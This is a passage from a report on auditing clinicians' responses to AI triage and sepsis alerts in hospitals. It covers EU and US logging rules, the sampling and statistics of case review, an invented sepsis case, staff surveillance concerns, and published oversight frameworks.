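Hospitals can avoid several of these problems by choosing software that saves a record of each run. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a platform for medical images that logs the inputs, output, time, model version and clinician's interaction every time a model runs. Clinicians can agree or disagree with a result, correct it, report poor image quality and record what they did next. But those who give a negative rating then have to answer a questionnaire,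 which might encourage busy clinicians to click "agree". They also give feedback only after seeing the AI's result, so the platform does not capture what they would have concluded without it.

### European rules on logging and oversight

The EU AI Act classifies systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. Article 12 will require these systems to record events automatically, so that the maker and the hospital can identify risks and monitor the system in use. Makers and hospitals must each keep the logs they control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26). The instructions for use must, where relevant, explain how hospitals can collect, store and interpret the logs.

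Article 14, on human oversight, requires makers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and decide not to use it. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet because an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The 2027 date applies to uses that the Act itself lists, including emergency triage. The 2028 date applies to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, and so to many sepsis alerts and imaging tools. An emergency triage tool that is also a medical device could fall into both groups, and its maker would need legal advice on which date applies.

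The Act leaves most of a log's contents open and sets a detailed minimum only for certain systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Logs for those systems must include who verified each result. Triage systems have no such requirement, so a hospital could comply without recording which nurse looked at a suggestion.

Six months is also a short time to keep logs. In the example of the woman who waited three hours, the family complained eight months after the decision. By then, the hospital could lawfully have deleted the logs unless another rule required it to keep them longer.

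### US rules and accreditation guidance

The security rule under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, requires hospitals and the companies that handle electronic patient data for them to have audit controls, which record and examine activity in systems containing that data. The rule does not list the events to record, and its six-year retention period covers required documentation without mentioning audit logs. Because the audit requirement is meant to detect improper access, a log can satisfy it by showing that a clinician opened a patient's summary page without showing the AI triage score on that page.

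A second set of rules governs federally certified EHR software. Since January 2025, the HTI-1 rule has required certified products to provide information about the predictive models their developers supply, including each model's intended use, training data and test performance. This information helps a hospital judge a model but does not record anyone's use of it.

HTI-1 also requires certified software to let users give feedback on "evidence-based" decision support, such as fixed clinical rules, and to export that feedback with the action taken, the user, the date and the location. Such records would be useful for auditing AI triage, but the requirement does not cover predictive models. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing the requirements for information about models. Before relying on those requirements, an auditor should check the current text of the rule and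 the version to which the hospital's EHR is certified.

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance on responsible AI use. It recommends that hospitals monitor AI tools after launch and report AI safety events confidentially. The guidance is voluntary and does not call for logging how each clinician responds to a tool's output.

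*AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that an issue brief from the American Medical Association, which represents US physicians, proposes distinct responsibilities for physicians, developers and healthcare organisations using clinical AI. According to Balonis, physicians would answer for the judgement they can meaningfully exercise, and hospitals for how they select, implement and monitor AI. This policy position is not law, but if courts or insurers adopted it, hospitals would have a stronger reason to preserve what was on the screen, because deciding what a physician could reasonably have caught requires knowing what she could see.

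The following table compares the main gaps with the European and US rules. It assumes the European duties take effect as planned.

| Missing evidence | EU AI Act | US rules |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement | Not required | Not required |
| Glance at a score | Not required | Not required; audit logs may show that a page was open |
| Phone call or bedside talk | Not required | Not required |
| True reason for an override | Not required | Not required; feedback export covers fixed rules, not predictive models |
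| Reassurance from no alert | Logs may include low scores, but not their effect on staff | Not required |
| Personal chatbot | Generally outside the duties if its maker does not intend it for triage | Generally outside the hospital's audit controls |
| Overwritten output or missing version | Logging duty should help, but the Act does not list these fields for triage | HIPAA does not specify these fields |
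| Logs held by a vendor | Vendor must keep them, but the hospital may still need a contract to obtain them | Depends largely on the contract |
| Short retention | At least six months | HIPAA gives no explicit period for audit logs |

The rules will do most for evidence about the software and least for evidence about the clinician.

### The claim that oversight ends at launch

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none of the studies described a formal mechanism for clinicians to continue oversight after launch. The article names neither the review nor its authors, so readers cannot use it to check how they chose the 12 studies or what they counted as a formal mechanism. The finding should not go into a hospital's safety case until someone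 can identify the original paper.

Evans (2026) reports a similar finding with a clearer source. The review covered 32 publications and found no framework that suggested involving clinicians in monitoring decision-support software once it was on the market. This cannot confirm Yesil's figure, because Evans reviewed published recommendations and Yesil's figure concerns what happened in 12 sets of deployments.

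Yesil also infers more than the figure supports by treating studies that reported no mechanism as evidence that monitoring was "entirely absent". Researchers who write about a model's accuracy may not mention a monthly meeting where nurses discuss its alerts. Some hospitals have certainly continued to involve clinicians. Duke and Bern both changed their rules for calls or alarms in response to clinicians' feedback.

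The evidence that hospitals leave monitoring until late is better documented. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* retrospectively applied a readiness checklist for England's National Health Service to two AI deployments. At launch, plans for monitoring and rules for stopping the tool were less complete than arrangements for buying it and protecting patients' data. Two deployments are too few to describe the whole service, and the researchers did not formally test whether different people would score the checklist the same way.

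Hospitals that want to monitor how clinicians use AI triage outputs have few agreed methods to follow. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, still lists as a question for future research how to measure overreliance, alert fatigue and loss of skill alongside a model's usual performance figures.

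## How to combine the sources in one audit

Logs, charts, interviews and incident reports miss different things, so a hospital learns more by using all four for the same patients than by using each separately. Researchers seldom do this. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviewed 45 studies and found only five that measured clinicians' performance, attitudes and actions together.

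The procedure below is for one tool in a hypothetical hospital. The tool suggests an urgency level at the emergency desk, and managers have assured the safety committee that nurses check every low-urgency suggestion.

### Stating the claim

The auditor can't test the managers' claim until someone decides what counts as a check. The auditor might narrow the claim to say that when the tool suggests level 4 or 5 for a patient with an abnormal vital sign, the nurse repeats that reading before entering a level. The auditor could use the record to disprove this narrower claim, but it covers only part of what the managers meant, because a nurse can also check a suggestion by looking closely at the patient.

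Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, explain why the claim should come before the data. In their example, companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report how often the automated system disengaged. Readers have used the counts to compare companies, although each chose its own roads and test conditions. Override counts can be misread in the same way. A low count could mean that the tool is good, that nurses accept whatever it suggests, or that half the workstations don't display its suggestions.

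Lin and colleagues propose writing down the conditions for a valid comparison before interpreting the data. For this audit, one page is enough. It should state the claim, the denominator, the shifts and desks covered, and the result that would count against the claim, such as a missing repeat reading in more than 5% of cases.

### Mapping the work and joining the logs

The auditor then watches several shifts, including a night and a busy afternoon. She may find that an assistant takes the repeat readings and writes them on paper, in which case the nurses would wrongly appear careless in the EHR.

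While watching, she lists every place the output appears, which might include a coloured column on the department's tracking board and a line on the printed handover sheet as well as the triage panel. A nurse who never opens the panel may still have seen the colour. She should also list people who receive the output by mistake. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a prompt about hospital patients' home medicines that also fired when outpatient clinicians opened the record. Clinicians who receive an alert by mistake like this are right to dismiss it at once.

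Next, she joins the logs into a table with one row per patient. She starts from the list of arrivals, because the model log omits patients for whom the tool never ran. Each row holds the tool's suggestion, where and when it appeared, who was logged in, any repeat readings, the triage level entered and what happened next. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a template for organising human oversight, warns in a radiology example of incomplete logging and of totals that hide clinically important errors. She can find both problems early, with little effort, by comparing 20 rows with the full charts by hand.

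### Choosing which cases to review

An audit of overrides alone will miss overreliance, because a nurse who overrode a suggestion did not follow it. Overrides are the obvious cases to review, since the log marks them and each one shows that somebody disagreed with the AI, but the sample needs four groups.

| Group | Emergency desk | Ward with sepsis alerts | What a review can find |
|---|---|---|---|
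| Agreement | Nurse enters the suggested level | Clinician confirms the alert | Wrong advice followed, checks skipped |
| Disagreement | Nurse enters another level | Clinician dismisses the alert | Good advice rejected, AI errors caught |
| Unopened | Nurse never opens the panel | Nobody opens the alert | Display faults, warnings that reached no one |
| Never flagged | Tool makes no suggestion | No alert fires | Patients the tool skipped, false reassurance |

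Suppose that over six months the tool made 4,000 suggestions covered by the claim, and the auditor reviews 60 random charts from each of the first three groups.

| Group | Suggestions | Charts reviewed | No repeat reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse entered the suggested level | 3,600 | 60 | 6 (10%) |
| Nurse entered a more urgent level | 300 | 60 | 0 (0%) |
| Nurse never opened the panel | 100 | 60 | 24 (40%) |

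If she had reviewed only the overrides, she would have reported that nurses always repeat the reading. Pooling the 180 charts gives 17%, which is too high because the small unopened group supplies a third of the charts. Weighting each group by its size gives the right estimate:

(3,600 × 10% + 300 × 0% + 100 × 40%) ÷ 4,000 = 10%

That is about 400 patients, and the claim fails. The estimate is rough because 6 out of 60 is consistent with a true share of about 4% to 20% among the agreements.

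To show that the AI caused nurses to skip readings, the auditor would also need the rate of repeat readings from before the launch, or from a period when the output was hidden.

Leaving out a group limits what an audit can conclude. In the Kenyan chart review described earlier, Agweyu and colleagues sampled only visits in which clinicians had asked for the tool's fullest advice. Clinicians used the tool in 46.8% of the 78,366 consultations in that period, so the review excluded the more than half in which they did not use it. The researchers acknowledge that clinicians may have used the tool more for complex cases.

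Patients who were never flagged are the hardest group to sample well. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, use the term "AI Omission Trust" for treating the absence of an alert as evidence that a patient is safe. They suggest measuring how often staff independently recheck vital signs when the tool gives no alert. Most unflagged patients are well, so a random sample of 60 charts might not include a single missed case of sepsis. The auditor can add a second sample of unflagged patients who went to intensive care or started antibiotics within a day. This sample helps find missed cases, but she must leave it out of any rate because she chose the patients for their outcomes.

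### No failures in 100 cases

Suppose another hospital reviews 100 random cases and finds that nurses made the check in all of them. The true failure rate could still be about 3%. If nurses failed to check in 3% of all cases, the chance of drawing 100 cases without a failure would be:

0.97^100 = 0.048, or about 5%

The higher the true failure rate, the less likely a sample is to contain no failures. By convention, statisticians set the upper limit at the rate where that chance falls to 5%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, by Quigley, Revie and Dawson, gives a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3/n when n cases contain no failures. It works for samples of at least 30. To bring the limit down to 1%, the hospital would need 300 cases without a failure.

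The 3% is a pessimistic limit, and the true rate is probably lower. Quigley and colleagues suggest 0.4/n as a single best estimate, which gives 0.4% here. A safety committee should see both numbers. With 4,000 suggestions, 0.4% would mean 16 unchecked patients, and 3% would mean 120.

The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure. If they notice only half, the upper limit rises to about 6%.

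A sample of 100 cases provides much less evidence about overreliance than it seems to, because a nurse can follow wrong advice only when the tool gives it. If the tool is wrong in 5% of cases, the sample contains about five chances to observe overreliance. Even if nurses follow the wrong advice in none of those five, the 95% upper limit on the rate at which they follow it is 45%, because 0.55^5 is about 0.05. The hospital could therefore report no failures in 100 cases while its nurses accepted nearly half of the tool's mistakes. To study overreliance, the auditor has to look for cases in which the tool was wrong and review as many as possible.

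### Reviewing the charts and asking the staff

Reviewers should read each chart in the stages described earlier, with the AI output hidden until they have recorded a triage level. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), which examines errors by clinical AI systems, similarly lets raters write their own correction before they see any text drafted by a model.

The same work gives reason to be cautious about reviewers' verdicts. In a pilot, ten raters judged the same 50 suspected errors. Their agreement beyond chance, measured with a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.28 on whether there was an error, 0.16 on whether it could cause moderate or severe harm, and 0.04 on whether it was unacceptable. Kappa may understate their agreement if most of the 50 were clear errors, but the last figure is close to what guessing would produce. A hospital should therefore ask reviewers narrow questions,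 such as whether the nurse repeated the reading, and have a second person review a share of the charts.

Interviews must happen within days of the case, so most cases in a sample drawn from six months of records are too old. The auditor can instead draw a few cases from all four groups each week and interview those clinicians promptly. The interviewer should not know the chart reviewers' verdict, because the questions could reveal it.

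Finally, the auditor checks whether anyone filed incident reports about the failures she found, which gives a rough idea of how much the incident system misses. She also looks up every incident report about the triage desk in her joined table. If a report describes a blank panel at a workstation, but the table shows that a suggestion was displayed there, her record of exposure is wrong, perhaps for hundreds of other patients too.

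### A sepsis case with conflicting evidence

In an invented case on a ward, a sepsis alert about a 71-year-old woman reaches Nurse Doyle's phone at 03:10:00, and the log records a dismissal four seconds later. Dr Amin orders antibiotics at 03:30. His note mentions fever and low blood pressure but not the alert. Two days later, Doyle remembers telling Amin that the woman looked septic, but doesn't remember when that conversation took place.

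An auditor who saw only the alert log would record an ignored alert. If she also saw the order time, she might count a success because treatment followed within 20 minutes, but the two records together are consistent with at least five explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Doyle read the alert, cleared it and called Amin because of it | A call just after 03:10; Amin remembers hearing about an alert | Sepsis tests ordered before 03:10 |
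| Doyle had already told Amin, so the alert was redundant | A call or test order before 03:10 | Both remember speaking only after the alert |
| Doyle cleared the alert by habit, and Amin acted on something else | Amin opened a new blood result just before ordering | Amin names Doyle's call as his reason |
| Somebody else cleared the alert | The rota puts another nurse in charge of that phone | Doyle remembers clearing it |
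| They spoke only after the order, about giving the drugs | The only call came after 03:30 | Amin, asked separately, remembers speaking first |

The auditor finds a two-minute call from Doyle to Amin at 03:12. The EHR shows that Doyle had entered a blood pressure of 86/50 at 03:07, and the model log shows that the 03:10 run used this reading. Amin says Doyle called about the blood pressure. He does not remember an alert.

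The call makes it unlikely that Doyle and Amin spoke only after the order, and Amin's account makes it unlikely that he acted on something else. But the low reading both set off the alert and gave Doyle a reason to call, so she may have been about to pick up the phone when the alert arrived. Four seconds is long enough to read "possible sepsis, bed 12" but too short to show that she thought about it. Doyle says she would have called anyway, which is plausible, but most nurses would prefer to believe that about themselves.

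A group of similar cases might settle whether the alert mattered, which further questions about this one night are unlikely to do. The auditor could compare patients who scored just above the alert threshold with patients who scored just below it, measuring how soon nurses called a doctor after a low blood pressure reading.

### Grading each finding

The auditor should grade confidence in each finding separately, because a single case can firmly support one finding and leave another uncertain. On a simple three-grade scale, confidence is high if at least two sources with different weaknesses support the finding and the auditor has ruled out the main rival explanations. It is moderate if one good source supports the finding and the rival explanations are unlikely but still possible. It is low if a rival explanation fits the evidence about equally well.

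| Finding | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Doyle told Amin about the patient before he ordered antibiotics | High | Phone record and both accounts agree |
| Doyle herself cleared the alert | Moderate | Her login and phone, but nobody saw her do it |
| The alert prompted the call | Low | The blood pressure reading explains it equally well |

Two logs don't always count as independent sources. The alert log and the audit log both identify Doyle by her login, so if a colleague was using her phone, both would be wrong in the same way. Two people should grade each finding without consulting each other, and the report should include how often their grades differed.

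### The objection that the audit is surveillance

Hospitals built audit logs to protect patients' privacy, so a nurse could reasonably object to an audit that uses them to time her work to the second. According to *Measuring Time Clinicians Spend Using EHRs in the Inpatient Setting*, 53% of US hospitals in a 2018 survey were already using EHR data to track how long clinicians spent on documentation.

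Burden, Keniston and colleagues (2025), in *Big brother or big opportunity?*, asked hospital clinicians about audit log data. In December 2023 they held seven online focus groups with 16 leaders of hospitalist groups (doctors who care for inpatients), each from a different organisation, and all 16 also completed a survey. The leaders mostly described inexperience. They were unfamiliar with the data, had limited access to it and lacked the tools and training to use it. Their organisations had no established protocols for responding to findings. The leaders doubted the data's accuracy, worried about misuse and said that attitudes depended on local culture, but they were also excited about many possible uses.

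The study was about audit logs in general, not AI. The 16 were also leaders, who are more likely to receive reports on other people's clicks than to be the subject of them, and they had chosen to attend a professional society's interest group. Triage nurses might be more hostile. The missing protocols are the most worrying finding, because if a hospital collects data on individuals without deciding how to respond, whichever manager sees the data first will decide.

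One argument for auditing is that it can benefit staff. If a hospital's safety case depends on nurses catching the AI's mistakes, nurses will be blamed when they miss one, even if they had no fair chance to catch it. An audit can establish whether they had that chance. If nurses had 20 seconds per patient on the nights when they skipped checks, the auditor should report the staffing before anyone looks at which nurses were involved.

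This argument holds only if the hospital uses the results that way. Tawfik, Rule and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Domains for Measuring Health Care Delivery With Electronic Health Record Metadata*, warn that people are more likely to game a measure once it affects decisions, and that improving a measure may not improve what it is meant to measure. If managers criticise nurses for dismissing alerts within five seconds, some nurses will start waiting six seconds. If managers reward agreement with the tool, nurses will have a reason to follow its mistakes. The auditor can look for a sudden cluster of responses just past any limit that managers have announced. She can also check whether care changed too, for instance whether repeat readings became more common. It is safer not to set targets for clicks.

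Tawfik and colleagues also point out that an analyst may label a necessary variation "deviant". A nurse who always waits for a blood result before calling the doctor and a nurse who forgets to call would both stand out in the logs, so someone who knows the work has to tell them apart.

Discipline and lawsuits are a harder problem, because the hospital does not fully control them. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* explains that an audit trail used in a malpractice case can help show whether a clinician saw an important note at once or hours later. Doyle's four-second dismissal would look terrible in court without the phone record. The log exists whether or not the hospital audits it, but the audit creates new evidence, such as interview notes in which a nurse admits she rarely reads the alerts. Legal protection for such notes varies, so the hospital should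 get legal advice before the first interview and tell staff truthfully what it can keep confidential.

Several safeguards would make the audit easier to accept:

- Staff representatives help to write the one-page plan, which limits the data to this audit.
- Someone outside the nurses' line of management holds the key that links names to codes.
- Managers receive results by team, and only for teams large enough that nobody can identify a colleague.
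- Clinicians can see their own data and correct it.
- The plan says in advance what would break confidentiality, such as evidence of deliberate harm.

Team-level reporting can hide differences between clinicians. Tawfik and colleagues cite studies from two of the largest EHR vendors in which use of the software varied far more between clinicians than between organisations. A team average of 90% could mean that everyone skips an occasional check or that one nurse in ten never makes any. The auditor can find out which by analysing coded individual data, provided the hospital has not promised never to look below team level. The auditor can then report the pattern without names and privately offer help to a nurse who makes no checks.

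### Published frameworks and whether anyone has tested them

Several frameworks from 2026 include clinicians' responses. Karraz and Shahin set out six steps, from describing the setting to tracking changes over time, and apply them to an imaginary sepsis tool in an emergency department. Their measures include how often clinicians agree with incorrect alerts, how often they recheck vital signs when no alert fires, and whether rechecking declines over 12 months. They conclude that routinely collectable data would be enough. That seems optimistic, because another measure is how often clinicians document independent reasoning, and busy nurses may not record their reasoning even when it is sound.

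Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues (2026), in *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement*, focus on linking data on exposure, action and outcome. They score each use of AI from 1 to 5 on four scales: the complexity of the data, the severity of the disease, the complexity of the clinical question and the degree of AI involvement. They recommend closer monitoring for uses with higher scores. Early sepsis detection scores 5 for severity, but they advise treating deaths as only weakly attributable to the tool unless the analysis adjusts strongly for other causes. A hospital following this advice would judge its sepsis tool mainly on measures closer to the alert, such as the time from alert to action.

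Sebin and Karaman Sebin add a schedule to the pathway described at the start. They propose reviewing clinicians' responses before launch, soon afterwards and whenever the workflow changes. If clinicians' reliance on the tool looks unsafe, the hospital would restrict and retest it. Each hospital would set its own limits beforehand.

| Framework or method | Clinicians' responses it covers | Testing so far |
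|---|---|---|
| Karraz and Shahin | Agreement with wrong alerts, rechecks when no alert fires | Imaginary example only |
| Kirchhoff and colleagues | Actions after exposure, override patterns by user group | No patient data; two authors scored the examples |
| Sebin and Karaman Sebin | Agreement with wrong advice, overrides, time spent verifying | No prospective validation |
| Kenyan chart review by Agweyu and colleagues | Changes between the first and final note | Used on 1,469 primary-care visits |

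The Kenyan method is the only one of the four that its developers have applied to real patients. They did so outside hospitals, and the method cannot show which changes the AI caused.

A hospital could check its own audit against direct observation, a test that none of these researchers report. While watching the triage desk, observers record whether each nurse looked at the suggestion, what she said about it and whether she changed her mind. They then seal their notes, and a separate team audits the same visits from the logs, charts and interviews. If many of the findings the team graded "high" conflict with the notes, the grades are too generous, and the hospital should correct them before the safety committee relies on them.
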